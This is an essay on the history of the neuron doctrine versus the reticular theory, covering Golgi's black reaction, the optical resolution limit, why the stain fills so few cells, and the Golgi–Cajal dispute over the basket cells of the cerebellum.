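# Neuron doctrine versus reticular theory, and the problem of staining artifacts

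## The two theories and what a light microscope could show

The neuron doctrine is the view that the nervous system consists of separate cells, called neurons, which touch or nearly touch but do not fuse. Its rival, the reticular theory, was the view that nerve cells join in one continuous network (*reticulum* is Latin for a small net). The dispute ran from about 1871, when the German anatomist Joseph von Gerlach described such a network, to the 1950s, when electron microscopes showed a gap between one neuron and the next. The best-known opponents were Camillo Golgi, of the University of Pavia, and Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish specialist in the microscopic structure of tissue. Both relied on the same stain, the black reaction, which Golgi published in 1873. They shared a Nobel Prize in 1906 and contradicted each other in their prize lectures.

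Anatomists asked whether nerve cells were contiguous, touching but separated by a boundary, or continuous, sharing one interior. By the 1870s biologists had accepted for a generation that plants and animals consist of cells, so a nervous system without such boundaries would have been a large exception. De Carlos and Borrell (2007), in *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi*, attribute the delay in applying the cell theory to the brain partly to the lack of a stain that showed how cell bodies, fibres and fine end branches belonged together.

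### Nerve cells and how anatomists prepared them

A neuron has a cell body, which holds the nucleus, and two kinds of branches, called dendrites and axons. Dendrites receive signals, and a neuron usually has several fairly short ones. It usually has only one axon, which can run a long way, often inside a fatty sheath of myelin, and gives off side branches (collaterals) before dividing at its end. A synapse is where an axon passes a signal to another cell, most often at a dendrite or the cell body. At a chemical synapse, a gap of about 10 to 20 nanometres, the synaptic cleft, separates the two cells (DeFelipe, 2025, *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method*). The terms "dendrite" (1889), "axon" (1896) and "synapse" (1897) were coined after the dispute began, and Golgi wrote instead of "protoplasmic processes" (dendrites) and the "nervous" process (the axon).

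Fresh brain is soft and nearly colourless, so anatomists have to prepare it before they can see its structure under a microscope. They first fix the tissue, using a chemical or physical treatment to harden and preserve it. *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries* (Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues, 2019) reports that Golgi left blocks of brain in potassium dichromate for anything from a day to fifty days or more. Anatomists then stain the tissue, either with a dye that binds to some component of the cell or, as in Golgi's black reaction, with a metal salt that settles out inside the cell. Golgi stained the whole block before cutting it into sections with a razor or a microtome (a slicing machine), but with most dyes anatomists cut first. Finally, they soak the sections in alcohol and oils until light passes through them.

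Gerlach stained tissue with carmine, a red dye, and with gold chloride. These coloured the cell bodies and the thicker parts of their branches but not the finest twigs. Any statement about how the twigs ended, including his own, therefore went beyond what the stains showed.

### Three accounts of how nerve cells connect

Gerlach, professor of anatomy at Erlangen, set out his theory in 1871 and 1872. In DeFelipe's summary, the theory described two networks, one of dendrites and one of axons. An axon could arise directly from a cell body or indirectly from the dendritic network, so nerve cells were connected in two ways. Bentivoglio and colleagues call the result a syncytium, a mass of living matter with many nuclei and no membranes dividing it. In *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, Bock quotes Gerlach's paper of May 1872 on a coarse mesh of myelinated fibres already visible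 at a magnification of 60. That observation may well have been correct, but seeing a mesh of thick fibres at low power doesn't establish that the thinnest branches fuse, as the theory required.

Golgi kept the idea of a network but rejected Gerlach's claim that dendrites fuse to form part of it. Using the black reaction, he found that dendrites are not fused, which the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies (FENS, 2020) lists among his discoveries. He followed many of them to the surface of the brain or the wall of a blood vessel, where they stopped, and he inferred that they mainly feed the cell. His "diffuse nerve network" consisted only of axon branches. He had distinguished two types of cell by their axons. In the first type, the axon gives off collaterals but keeps its identity, and usually becomes a myelinated fibre. In the second, it divides repeatedly near the cell until, as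 he put it, it loses its individuality. He thought that the collaterals of the first type, the whole axons of the second and the end branches of fibres arriving from elsewhere all joined in the grey matter, the part of the brain and spinal cord that contains the cell bodies.

Whether "ran together" meant "fused" is less clear than most summaries suggest. De Carlos and Borrell write that the axons in Golgi's network were joined by anastomosis, the direct joining of two branches into one, and Bock says Golgi insisted on a physical join. Yet in his Nobel lecture, *The neuron doctrine*, Golgi (1906) said that in a mesh so fine it was "no longer necessary to invoke a material connection" between fibres. He thought that bare fibres running side by side, with frequent contacts, were more than enough for an impulse to pass in any direction. But he also reported fibre-to-fibre connections that formed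 a closed lattice, and a few sentences later he concluded that the network "proves the anatomical and functional continuity between nerve cells". These remarks are hard to reconcile. The most charitable reading is that continuity, for Golgi, mainly meant that impulses could spread freely through the whole network, and that he thought fusion occurred in places but was not necessary.

The third account was that nerve cells are separate. Wilhelm His in Leipzig reached it in 1886 from human embryos, August Forel in Zurich in January 1887 from the effects of cutting nerve fibres, and the Norwegian zoologist Fridtjof Nansen later that year from marine animals. According to Bock, none of them knew of the others' work. Nansen wrote cautiously that direct anastomosis between the processes of nerve cells "does not exist, as a rule". Cajal took up the question in 1888, using the black reaction on the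 brains of birds. He confirmed that dendrites end freely and added that axons and their collaterals do too, against the cell bodies and dendrites of other cells. In 1891 the Berlin anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer reviewed this work in a medical weekly and named the separate unit the "neuron". Cajal later complained that Waldeyer had merely popularised Cajal's results and invented a word.

The two Nobel laureates thus agreed on more than their reputations suggest. In *The structure and connexions of neurons*, the lecture he gave the day after Golgi's, Ramón y Cajal (1906) credited Golgi with showing that dendrites are separate. Both men thought that an impulse could cross from one fibre to another without fusion. They disagreed about the fine branches of the axon. Cajal saw these branches end on the cell bodies and dendrites of other neurons, in "contiguity but not in continuity", while Golgi saw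 them pass by those cells and become lost among other axon branches. They also disagreed about what dendrites do and whether a single nerve cell does anything by itself.

### What the neuron doctrine includes

That last disagreement is not really about boundaries at all, and it points to a difficulty with the phrase "neuron doctrine", which covers several claims. Golgi, although he opposed the doctrine, gave a serviceable division of it:

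- Anatomy: the adult neuron, with its cell body, dendrites and axon, is one cell.
- Origin: each neuron develops from a single embryonic cell.
- Function: each neuron is an independent working unit.

Some later statements of the neuron doctrine add that the neuron is the nutritional unit, in which the cell body keeps the branches alive.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Skeletal muscle fibres begin as separate cells and then fuse, so a separate origin does not guarantee separateness in the adult. Golgi raised this objection to the evidence from embryos, saying that even if nerve cells start out independent, nobody had shown that they stay so. Cells can also be distinct and yet act only in groups. Golgi's example of group action was the dentate gyrus, a strip of tissue in the hippocampus. He concluded that it acts as a whole because the incoming fibres and the axons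 of the local cells break up together in one common layer. That conclusion could be true even if he was wrong about the anatomy, so a micrograph of a free ending would not have refuted it.

Guillery (2007), in *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory*, objects to treating the neuron doctrine as the cell theory applied to nerves. He argues that the doctrine makes claims beyond the cell theory, and that in many instances these no longer fit the evidence. He would still keep the doctrine as a practical tool for tracing the brain's long pathways.

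Dynamic polarization is often associated with the neuron doctrine but is not part of it. It is the hypothesis that impulses move in one direction through a neuron, in by the dendrites and cell body and out by the axon. Cajal developed it alongside the Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten and put it forward as a general law in 1891. He argued from the eye and the nose, where the direction of conduction is known because the stimulus arrives at one end. The dendrites there always faced the incoming signal, and he extended the rule by analogy to the rest of the nervous system. But cells can be separate without conducting in only one direction. Waldeyer's own summary of 1891, in the passage that Golgi read out, allowed conduction in either direction, and Golgi was surely correct that dynamic polarization was one interpretation of nerve function and not an essential part of the neuron theory.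 Later anatomists sometimes flagged the assumption. When Cajal's pupil Rafael Lorente de Nó drew the circuits of the hippocampus in 1934, he warned that his arrows followed Cajal's law and that the diagram would mean something quite different if the law failed.

### From Gerlach to the electron microscope

The main dates, as DeFelipe and Bock give them, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1871–72 | Gerlach describes a network of joined dendrites and axons |
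| 1873 | Golgi publishes the black reaction |
| 1877 | Edward Schäfer, in London, finds the nerve fibres of a jellyfish distinct from one another |
| 1886–87 | His, Forel and Nansen argue for separate cells |
| 1888 | Cajal reports free axon endings in the brains of birds |
| 1889 | Cajal shows his slides in Berlin and wins over Albert von Kölliker, the senior figure in German histology |
| 1891 | Waldeyer introduces the word "neuron"; Cajal states dynamic polarization as a law |
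| 1897 | Charles Sherrington, an English physiologist, introduces the word "synapse" |
| 1906 | Golgi and Cajal share the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine |
| 1933 | Cajal publishes his last long defence of the neuron doctrine |
| 1950s | Electron micrographs show the synaptic cleft |

The 1906 Nobel Prize did not settle the dispute. Golgi and Cajal first met in Stockholm on 6 December, four days before the ceremony, and according to Bock they did not like each other. Count Karl Mörner, rector of the Karolinska Institute, presented the award for their work on the anatomy of the nervous system. In *Award ceremony speech*, Mörner (1906) listed the question of whether nerve fibres communicate with each other among the field's old puzzles, but he did not give an answer or mention that the two laureates disagreed about it. In his lecture the next day, Golgi said that the neuron doctrine was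 going out of favour, though he admitted that most physiologists, anatomists and pathologists still held it. Cajal replied on 12 December that in twenty-five years of observations he had found nothing to contradict the view that nerve cells are separate. In his memoirs, he accused Golgi of "pride and self-worship" for ignoring nearly everything others had published since the 1880s.

### The resolution limit

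Neither man could have won the argument by looking harder at the place where two cells meet. The reason is optical. In the 1870s Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the lens maker Carl Zeiss in Jena, found a limit to the detail that any light microscope can separate. Suppose the specimen is a fine grating whose lines lie a distance *d* apart. It splits the light into a beam that goes straight on and further beams to the sides, and the smaller *d* is, the wider the angle at which the side beams leave. The lens has to collect the straight beam and at least the first side beam, as Florida State University's microscopy pages explain; otherwise the spacing does not appear in the image. The best case is slanting illumination, in which the straight beam just enters at one edge of the lens and the side beam at the opposite edge. That gives

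*d* = λ / (2 × NA), with NA = *n* sin α.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture of the lens. NA depends on *n*, the refractive index of the medium between the specimen and the lens, and on α, half the angle of the cone of light the lens takes in.

For green light of 550 nanometres and a very good oil-immersion lens with an aperture of 1.4, *d* = 550 / 2.8, or about 196 nanometres. The synaptic cleft is 10 to 20 nanometres wide, so the smallest separation the lens can show is roughly ten to twenty times the width of the cleft. Many lenses of the period did worse. ZEISS gives apertures of around 0.65 for the dry achromatic lenses that preceded Abbe's improvements, and up to 1.25 for immersion lenses, for which *d* is 423 and 220 nanometres. (Bentivoglio and colleagues used a modern 0.65 lens on Golgi's surviving slides because they feared oil immersion would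 damage them.) A better lens would not have helped, because separating two edges 20 nanometres apart in green light would require an aperture of almost 14, and the aperture can never exceed the refractive index of the medium, which is about 1.5 for immersion oil.

The limit applies only to telling two objects apart, so a single axon branch thinner than 196 nanometres can still appear under the microscope if it is dark enough, though it looks thicker than it is. Anatomists could therefore follow a fine black thread to where the stain stopped, but they could not distinguish two threads with a 20-nanometre gap between them from two that had fused. No light micrograph from either side ever showed the gap, and Sherrington named the synapse without having seen its cleft. He argued from the behaviour of reflexes, and from what histologists could tell him, that a surface of separation was likely.

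Thick sections made things worse. Some of Golgi's are more than 150 micrometres thick, several hundred times the resolution limit, and a microscopist has to keep refocusing to follow a branch through them. Fibres that cross at slightly different depths can then look like fibres that join. Such a false join would be an artifact, a feature of an image or reading that comes from the preparation, the instrument or the analysis and not from the object studied. Artifacts could also hide a real join. If the silver failed to fill the last stretch of a branch, a fibre that continued into its neighbour would appear to end freely. Each side could therefore explain the other's best observations as artifacts. Golgi made such an argument in Stockholm, where he said that people suppose embryonic nerve cells are independent only because they cannot prove that closer connections exist.

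Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one theory. It can be temporary. Here it lasted, for the point of contact between nerve cells, until anatomists had the electron microscope, which uses a much shorter wavelength than visible light. People who study artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind present-day AI, face a similar problem. They examine millions of internal numbers with tools that first select and rearrange them. A pattern in the result may come from the network or from the tool, and the same results may fit several accounts of how the network works.

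## What the black reaction stains, and why so few cells

Golgi and Cajal both judged where nerve fibres end by following black threads of silver salt. Neither knew how the salt gets into a cell, how far it spreads or what stops it, so each had to make assumptions about these things to decide whether a fibre ended where its thread ended or continued unseen. Laboratories still use the method, but there is no accepted explanation for why it fills one cell and leaves dozens around it clear.

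### The procedure

Golgi had already worked with silver nitrate and with potassium dichromate, which he used to harden brain tissue. Histologists used silver nitrate by itself to outline the cells of linings, such as the inner wall of blood vessels, because it settles in the substance between the cells. According to Bentivoglio and colleagues, the crucial step in 1873 was to use silver nitrate instead of a dye after the dichromate. In brain tissue hardened with dichromate, silver blackened whole cells, not just their outlines.

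Golgi first put a small block of brain into a 2 to 2.5 percent solution of dichromate. In the slow version of the method, he waited four to six weeks, then tried a piece in silver nitrate. If the stain failed, he tried another piece eight days later. In a later, rapid version, he added osmium tetroxide, another hardening agent, and needed only three to seven days.

He then moved the block into silver nitrate, at a strength of 0.5 to 1 percent. Silver ions diffuse into tissue that is already full of dichromate, and the two react to form silver chromate, a dark salt that barely dissolves in water:

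4 Ag⁺ + Cr₂O₇²⁻ + H₂O → 2 Ag₂CrO₄ + 2 H⁺

The reaction releases acid, which favours dichromate over chromate, and this may be one reason the result depends on pH. In 1971 Fregerslev and colleagues studied the precipitate by X-ray powder diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles set by the spacing of their layers of atoms, so an unknown powder can be identified by comparing its pattern with those of known compounds. De Luca (2026), in *Back to the future*, cites their work in describing the deposit as silver chromate or the closely related silver dichromate.

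Vints, Vandael and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modernization of Golgi staining techniques for high-resolution, 3-dimensional imaging of individual neurons* that silver also forms a crust of crystals on exposed surfaces. An anatomist who stains the whole block before sectioning it, as Golgi did, can cut the crust away. The sections have to be thick, because a thin one would cut a cell's branches into unconnected pieces, but even in a thick section a long axon soon passes out of view. Kobayashi, Matsui and Nishii (2025) point out in *Historical trends in neuroanatomical tract-tracing techniques* that the anatomist usually has only the position of the axon's cut end to help find it in the next section.

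Golgi covered the finished sections with a thin layer of resin but advised against adding a glass coverslip, because sections under glass turned yellow and became useless within two or three years.

The finished section shows a few black cells, with their branches, on a clear yellow background. Cajal compared them to designs in Chinese ink on transparent Japanese paper. These cells are easy to see because the method leaves nearly all the others unstained. If every cell turned black, the section would be opaque.

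### Cajal's changes and the mercury version

Cajal had read a few indifferent lines about the black reaction in a French textbook, so he thought it was not worth trying. He changed his mind in 1887, when Luis Simarro, a psychiatrist in Madrid, showed him some good preparations (DeFelipe, citing Cajal's memoirs). He then altered the method in two ways.

One of Cajal's improvements to the method was double impregnation. After the silver bath, he returned the block of tissue to a mixture of dichromate and osmium tetroxide for a day or two, then put it through silver nitrate again. The second round often filled cells and fine branches that the first had missed, which made the notoriously erratic method somewhat more dependable.

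Cajal's other change was to use embryos and very young birds and mammals, whose axons have little or no myelin. Silver chromate seldom fills an axon inside its myelin sheath, so in an adult brain the black thread often stops a short way from the cell body, where the myelin begins. Young brains are also smaller, so more of an axon fits into one section. Cajal could therefore follow axons to their final branches far more often than in adults, but he had to argue that adult axons end in the same way.

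A third version of the stain, the Golgi–Cox method of 1891, uses mercuric chloride instead of silver nitrate. In *Optimising Golgi–Cox staining for use with perfusion-fixed brain tissue*, Bayram-Weston, Olsen and colleagues (2016) soaked mouse half-brains for 14 days in a single bath of mercuric chloride, potassium dichromate and potassium chromate, then treated the cut sections with ammonia. The ammonia turns the deposit black, and *Step by Step Golgi-Cox Staining for Cryosection* identifies the black substance as mercuric sulfide.

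Most laboratories regard the mercury version as more reliable than the silver one. Bayram-Weston and colleagues also tried silver on intact half-brains and stained no neurons, but De Luca stained many with a different silver protocol. The mercury and silver versions deposit different compounds by different routes, so a finding about which cells mercury stains may not hold for the silver version that Golgi and Cajal used.

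### How many cells, and which ones

Estimates of the share of neurons the method stains are rules of thumb. The usual one is 1 to 5 percent, the range that El-Dwairi, Al-Hussain and colleagues (2023) give for their silver variant in *Neuronal Cell Types in the Spinal Trigeminal Nucleus of the Camel Brain*. Bayram-Weston and colleagues put it at 3 to 5 percent of cells. SynapseWeb, a University of Texas site on the fine structure of synapses, gives 1 to 10 percent of neurons, and Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fluorescent Labeling Methods for Brain Structure Research*, give about 1 percent.

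Pasternak and Woolsey (1975), in *On the "selectivity" of the Golgi-Cox method*, counted stained and unstained neurons in one barrel, a cluster of cells in layer IV of the mouse's cortex that serves a single whisker. They examined the same barrel in ten hemispheres. After the Golgi–Cox stain they applied a Nissl stain, a dye that colours every cell body, so that they could count the cells the mercury had missed. The mercury had filled an average of 1.29 percent of the neurons, but the proportion varied threefold, from 0.73 to 2.26 percent, even though the tissue and the method were nominally the same each time.

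Pasternak and Woolsey also tested whether the stain selects cells at random. A barrel has sides crowded with cells and a sparser hollow, and mercury-filled cells appeared in each about as often as the Nissl counts predicted. The black cells were larger on average than the rest, by a statistically significant margin. But when the researchers dissolved the deposit out of the black cells and measured them again under the Nissl stain, the cells were smaller by roughly enough to account for the difference. The apparent preference for large cells was probably an artifact of measuring each cell together with its deposit. Pasternak and Woolsey concluded that the method stains barrel neurons at random. Smit and Colon (1969), in *Quantitative analysis of the cerebral cortex*, had already reported on the "aselectivity" of the Golgi–Cox stain in rabbits.

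Staining can be random within one small cluster of cells yet strongly biased between kinds of cell, and there is good evidence of this bias. De Luca stained the brains of five mice with silver and examined several regions. In the cortex, the stain favoured the large pyramidal cells of layer V and showed only some of the cells without spines. In the cerebellum, it showed the big Purkinje cells and the climbing fibres that wind around them, but no granule cells, although these are by far the most numerous neurons there. Other recipes do stain granule cells, and Cajal drew them, so the bias depends on both the recipe and the kind of cell.

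Small changes in procedure can greatly change which cells stain. Vints and colleagues cite a Golgi–Cox experiment in which a short, 48-hour bath at body temperature moved the stain from neurons to glia, the supporting cells of the brain. Southern Illinois University's *Cerebral cortex, Golgi stain* describes the choice of cells as more or less random but adds that masters of the technique can partly control which classes they stain. Age also matters, as Cajal's young animals showed for axons. De Luca lists developmental stage among the factors that affect the result, along with species, temperature, salt conditions, time in the bath and the cell's metabolic activity. So although the choice between two similar neighbouring cells can fairly be called random, the black cells on a slide should not be treated as a random sample of the tissue.

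### How the deposit starts and spreads

The best evidence about the mechanism comes from filming the reaction. In *Dynamics of the Golgi method*, Spacek (1989) mounted sections of cortex, already fixed and soaked in dichromate, under a coverslip. The sections were about 2 millimetres square and 100 micrometres thick. He replaced the dichromate with silver nitrate, recorded the reaction by time-lapse photography and video, stopped it with glycerol, and examined the same sections in an electron microscope.

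Within the first minutes, a fine dark precipitate formed along the edges of the section, and a brownish wave spread about 0.3 millimetres inwards. After roughly seven minutes, small shrub-like clumps appeared inside the section. Spacek called these nucleation centres because crystals first form there and then grow. Black threads grew out of them, mostly along dendrites and into cell bodies, though sometimes a cell body filled before its dendrites. The deposit usually advanced at 1 to 7 micrometres a minute, with early bursts of up to 3 micrometres a second. After half an hour it had almost stopped, and many neurons were more or less full. How far the staining went depended on the size of the section and how often Spacek renewed the silver.

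The electron micrographs showed the deposit beginning as scattered granules about 10 nanometres across, which grew and merged until they filled the width of the branch. It did not cross the cell's outer membrane. A follow-up paper, *Dynamics of Golgi impregnation in neurons* (1992), compared these sections with whole blocks and described a second way for the deposit to enter a cell, in which crystals grow from the tissue surface straight through a membrane cut by the knife. Either way, the deposit then fills the cell, but if a clump starts outside the cells, it spreads through the narrow gaps between them.

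Spacek proposes that staining is sparse because there are few nucleation centres, and a cell fills only if part of it lies within one. SynapseWeb adopts this account. It fits the dependence on silver supply and would explain why a cell tends to fill extensively or not at all. It might also explain some of the bias in which cells stain. If the centres form at scattered places, a cell with long, spreading branches is more likely to pass through one than a small, compact cell, which would fit De Luca's finding of stained Purkinje cells but no stained granule cells. This explanation of the bias is conjecture, and Pasternak and Woolsey's barrel cells can't be used to test it because they are all fairly small.

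The account also does not explain why a centre forms at one spot and not another. Contact with a centre does not seem to be enough to stain a cell. Brain tissue is so tightly packed that any visible clump must touch the branches of a great many cells, yet most of those cells stay clear.

Other proposed explanations are chemical. *Step by Step Golgi-Cox Staining for Cryosection* describes chromium salts that bind to proteins in the neuron, but all neurons contain protein, so this does not explain why only some of them stain. *Studies of the Impregnation of Nervous Tissue* proposed that all metallic stains depend on the tissue's reducing capacity, its tendency to give up electrons. That works well for stains in which the tissue or a developer turns silver ions into metallic silver, but it is harder to apply to the black reaction, because the silver in silver chromate is still ionic. The tissue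 could still act on the dichromate during hardening, so the idea isn't excluded, but it would need an extra step to explain why adjacent cells differ.

Recent work has mostly improved the staining procedure without settling its mechanism. In 2026, De Luca introduced a way to embed stained brain in paraffin so that it keeps for a week or more before cutting, and he describes the cells that stain as "apparently random". Bentivoglio and colleagues called the selectivity "still unexplained" in 2019. It is probably safest to treat nucleation as a good description of how a cell fills, and the selection of cells as an open problem.

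### The odds of seeing both cells at a contact

Sparse staining makes it hard to see how two cells connect, because both cells must be stained. Suppose the stain fills a share *p* of cells, each independently of the others. The chance that both cells at a given contact are stained is then *p* × *p*. At 2 percent, this is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 4 contacts in 10,000.

| Share of cells stained | Contacts with both partners stained | Stained partners of one black cell with 5,000 contacts |
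|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 2 percent | 1 in 2,500 | 100 |
| 5 percent | 1 in 400 | 250 |

The last column assumes that the anatomist starts from a cell that is already black, so only the chance that its partner is stained matters. If that cell has 5,000 contacts, each with a different neuron, and 2 percent of neurons stain, about 100 of its partners should also be black. A patient observer can therefore find stained pairs, even though they are rare among all contacts. In practice he will find fewer than the table suggests, because the stain often stops before the end of an axon and other branches hide some pairs.

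The assumption of independence is doubtful. If one nucleation centre fills several neighbours, black cells will come in groups, and the chance of a black pair becomes *p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between the two partners. With *p* at 2 percent, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance from 4 in 10,000 to almost 24. Bias between cell types can lower it instead. In De Luca's cerebellar sections, an observer could study the contacts between climbing fibres and Purkinje cells because both stained, but he could see no contact between a granule cell and a Purkinje cell, however many slides he searched, because the granule cells never stained.

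Because so few cells stain, Cajal saw at most one side of most contacts. A typical "free ending" in a Golgi section is a black branch that stops in clear yellow space, and the observer has to infer which cell it touches. This can be easy, as in the cerebellum, where axon branches form a basket that matches the shape of the Purkinje cell body inside it, whether or not that cell is stained. Elsewhere, there was weaker evidence that the cells touched and that they were not fused.

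### What a stopped deposit proves

Supporters of the neuron doctrine argued that the stain could reveal a boundary between two cells even when only one of them was visible. The deposit spreads through the inside of a cell, so if two cells shared one interior, it should continue from the first into the second. Instead it fills one cell to the tips of its branches and stops, from which they concluded that there must be a boundary at the tips.

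Spacek's micrographs support half of this argument by showing that a membrane stops the deposit. The other half, that the deposit stops only at a membrane, is not true in general. Myelin can stop it partway along an axon. In El-Dwairi and colleagues' camel brains, the most common type of stained neuron had a well-filled body and dendrites but no visible axon, although the same sections showed the axons of another type. Too short a bath can also leave neurons partly stained. Bayram-Weston and colleagues found only short lengths of dendrite after 10 days in the mercury solution and full trees after 14, and Vints and colleagues saw gaps along dendrites, where there are clearly no cell boundaries, after 8 or 14 days. Silver can also run out, as Spacek's experiments with its supply suggest, and alcohol can remove the deposit. Atlas of plant and animal histology's *Golgi technique in sections*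 warns that more than two or three minutes in the alcohol steps weakens or destroys the stain.

A single black tip therefore proves very little, but a repeated pattern is stronger evidence. A deposit that has run out should stop at arbitrary points and get further when the anatomist lengthens or repeats the bath, whereas one that has met a membrane should stop at the same kind of place in every preparation. Bayram-Weston and colleagues' dendrites fit the first pattern between day 10 and day 14. Cajal's axon endings seem to fit the second, since he reported them against the same kinds of cell in one animal after another, with both single and double impregnation. This is a reasonable case for real endings, but it is weaker if the finest twigs always stop taking the stain at about the same thickness, because false endings would then be regular too.

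The strength of the argument also depends on which network it is meant to refute. Gerlach's network ran through the dendrites, which are thick and fill easily. If he had been right, the silver should have spread from cell to cell, so the thousands of isolated black cells were strong evidence against him. Cajal wrote that the stain's images let anatomists "cast off the famous net of Gerlach". Golgi's network, however, ran only through the finest branches of the axons. To get from one cell body to another, the deposit would have to travel the length of an axon, pass through its thinnest twigs and come back up another. At 7 micrometres a minute, the top of Spacek's usual range, it would take well over two hours to travel a millimetre, and in his sections it had almost stopped after 30 minutes. Golgi's blocks stayed in silver far longer, so these figures do not apply directly, but they make it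 plausible that the stain would show cells in isolation even if their axons joined.

Golgi had a further reason not to be persuaded. He allowed that fibres in his network might only touch in places, and he had no reason to expect silver to cross there, so a deposit that stopped at such a contact was consistent with his theory. Still, he used the evidence unevenly. When a dendrite's black thread stopped at a blood vessel, he accepted that the dendrite ended there, but when an axon's thread faded out in the grey matter, he supposed that the axon continued into the network. He could have defended the difference, since the dendrite stopped at a landmark and the axon's branches grew finer until he lost them in a tangle. But that defence required him to judge which endings were real and which were failures of the stain, and the black reaction gave him no independent way to check that judgement.

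## Same stain, different drawings

Golgi and Cajal both drew the cerebellum, the folded structure at the back of the brain, but disagreed about where one kind of axon in it ends. Sotelo (2010), in *Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramon y Cajal*, calls the cerebellum "the battlefield of the neuron doctrine". It is a good test case because both men blackened these axons with the same reaction, followed them downwards and published what they saw.

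A cross-section of one fold of the cerebellum shows an outer, or molecular, layer, a single row of large Purkinje cell bodies beneath it, a granular layer crowded with tiny granule cells, and a core of white matter, made up of nerve fibres. The disputed axons belong to small nerve cells scattered through the molecular layer. Most anatomists denied that the layer contained such cells until Golgi stained them. Many of these cells are now called basket cells, after Cajal's description of how their axons end.

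### Where the axons of basket cells end

In *Sur l'origine et la direction des prolongations nerveuses de la couche moléculaire* (1889), Ramón y Cajal described an axon that runs sideways across the fold, above the Purkinje cells, and drops branches at intervals. Each branch thickens as it descends and breaks up into a tuft of short, knobbly twigs pressed against a Purkinje cell body. Tufts from several axons form one basket, whose lower end narrows like the tip of a paintbrush around the start of the Purkinje cell's own axon.

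Cajal examined preparations from humans, cats, dogs, guinea pigs, rabbits, hens and sparrows, and never saw a branch continue through the granular layer into the white matter. He therefore rejected Golgi's view that these cells connect with the nerve fibres below. He was "inclined to think" that the tufts were the true endings.

Four years earlier, Golgi had reported in *Sulla fina anatomia degli organi centrali del sistema nervoso* that the axon starts to branch within about 20 micrometres of the cell. Some axons dipped almost to the Purkinje cells and looped back up. Others split into four or more fibrils that ran almost straight down to near the granular layer, where he wrote that they "escape examination". He thought it obvious to suppose that they joined other nerve fibres. Some pages later he wrote that in several cases he had confirmed a connection between these cells and the tangle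 of fibres in the molecular layer, which he considered continuous with the tangle in the granular layer. So he did report seeing joins, but not at the level of the Purkinje cells, where Cajal placed the endings.

By 1906 this gap had closed. In his Nobel lecture Golgi said he had "verified" that the fibres only pass near the Purkinje cells on their way to the granular layer. He did not say which preparations had shown him this. He may have obtained better ones since 1885, as he was still examining brain tissue in 1899. The two lectures compare as follows:

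| | Golgi, 11 December 1906 | Ramón y Cajal, 12 December 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| At the Purkinje cell | Fibres run across the surface of the cell body | Twigs form a tight nest around the cell body |
| Below the Purkinje cell | Fibres divide without limit and enter the network of the granular layer | The nest tapers to a point and ends |
| Figure | A general view of the network and a detail, the latter an "exact reproduction after life" | A drawing labelled "semi-schematic" |

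The labels don't reliably show which figure was right. Sotelo reports that electron microscopy, above all Sanford Palay's work, confirmed almost all of Cajal's plan of the cerebellum, including the baskets. Golgi's figure, labelled an exact reproduction, showed fibres going to the wrong place.

Part of the disagreement may come from the preparations, since the "same stain" covers several recipes. To show these axons, Cajal left the tissue in a dichromate solution for five days or more, then in a mixture of dichromate and osmium for another three to five days, and then moved it to silver nitrate. He advised beginners to start with small birds such as sparrows and greenfinches, whose baskets are especially prominent. He also blamed Golgi's choice of recipe for some of his errors about the neighbouring granule cells. Cajal wrote that Golgi had invented the quick osmium version but had apparently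 not thought it worth trying on these cells.

Cajal checked the baskets without using silver. He treated a sparrow's cerebellum with osmic acid alone for 24 hours and cut thin sections. The baskets appeared as brown, streaky masses under the Purkinje cells, and each Purkinje cell's axon ran out through the tip of its basket, where the axon's myelin began. This was good evidence that the baskets were real structures and not clumps of silver, but it could not show whether every fibre in them stopped there.

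Golgi drew a similar network in the dentate gyrus, his example of nerve cells acting as a group. The axons of the small cells there mostly split close to the cell body into extremely fine filaments, which interlace with the incoming fibres. He wrote that his figure "gives an idea" of the resulting network, and that one "gets the impression" of a region common to both sets of fibres. This is more cautious than his wording on the baskets.

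Lorente de Nó's 1934 diagram of the hippocampus, which DeFelipe reproduces, shows the same axons with a definite destination. They leave the dentate gyrus in two bundles, one above and one below a neighbouring row of pyramidal cells, and pass impulses to those cells. The two drawings are at least partly compatible, since an incomplete stain might show only an axon's first fine branches, the part that Golgi drew.

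### Golgi's drawings before and after 1885

In *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi*, Raviola and Mazzarello (2011) compared the figures Golgi published between 1873 and 1885 with those in his 1906 Nobel lecture. In the early drawings of the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb, which receives the nerve fibres from the nose, each axon has its own separate tree of branches. In the 1906 drawing, branching and fused fibres fill the entire granular layer. Raviola and Mazzarello conclude that Golgi at first drew nerve cells as discrete units, and merged their axons only later in life, in a lecture defending the reticular theory.

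Golgi put some version of the reticular theory in writing about twenty years before he drew it in a picture of the cerebellum. In his 1885 monograph, he wrote that most kinds of cerebellar cell have axons that soon lose their individuality in a "diffuse" plexus. In one of its plates, which shows cells from the human cerebral cortex, he stopped drawing an axon where he could no longer follow it. According to Bentivoglio and colleagues, the legend explains that the axon became too thin to follow and was "destined to get lost in the diffuse net". How he thought the fibres joined in 1885 is less certain, since the words he used most, "weave" and "plexus", do not require fibres to fuse.

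The change in the drawings could also have an innocent explanation. Many of the early plates show only selected cells, with the axon in red so that the reader can follow it, and the cells therefore appear as separate trees. In 1906 Golgi wanted to show the whole mass of fibres in a layer, which looks like a net in a heavily stained section. *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) attributes his network to this illusion of overlapping, interlocking axons.

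Even so, a faithful copy of a tangle would leave it unclear whether most of the crossing branches were joined, and the 1906 figure shows fusions. Golgi knew that overlapping branches can look joined. In the monograph he noted that the dendrites of Purkinje cells look like a net at low power, but that a magnification of 300 is enough to show that they only interweave. This test was harder to apply to axon branches, which are much thinner than dendrites, and he needed a reason to think that the apparent joins in the granular layer were real.

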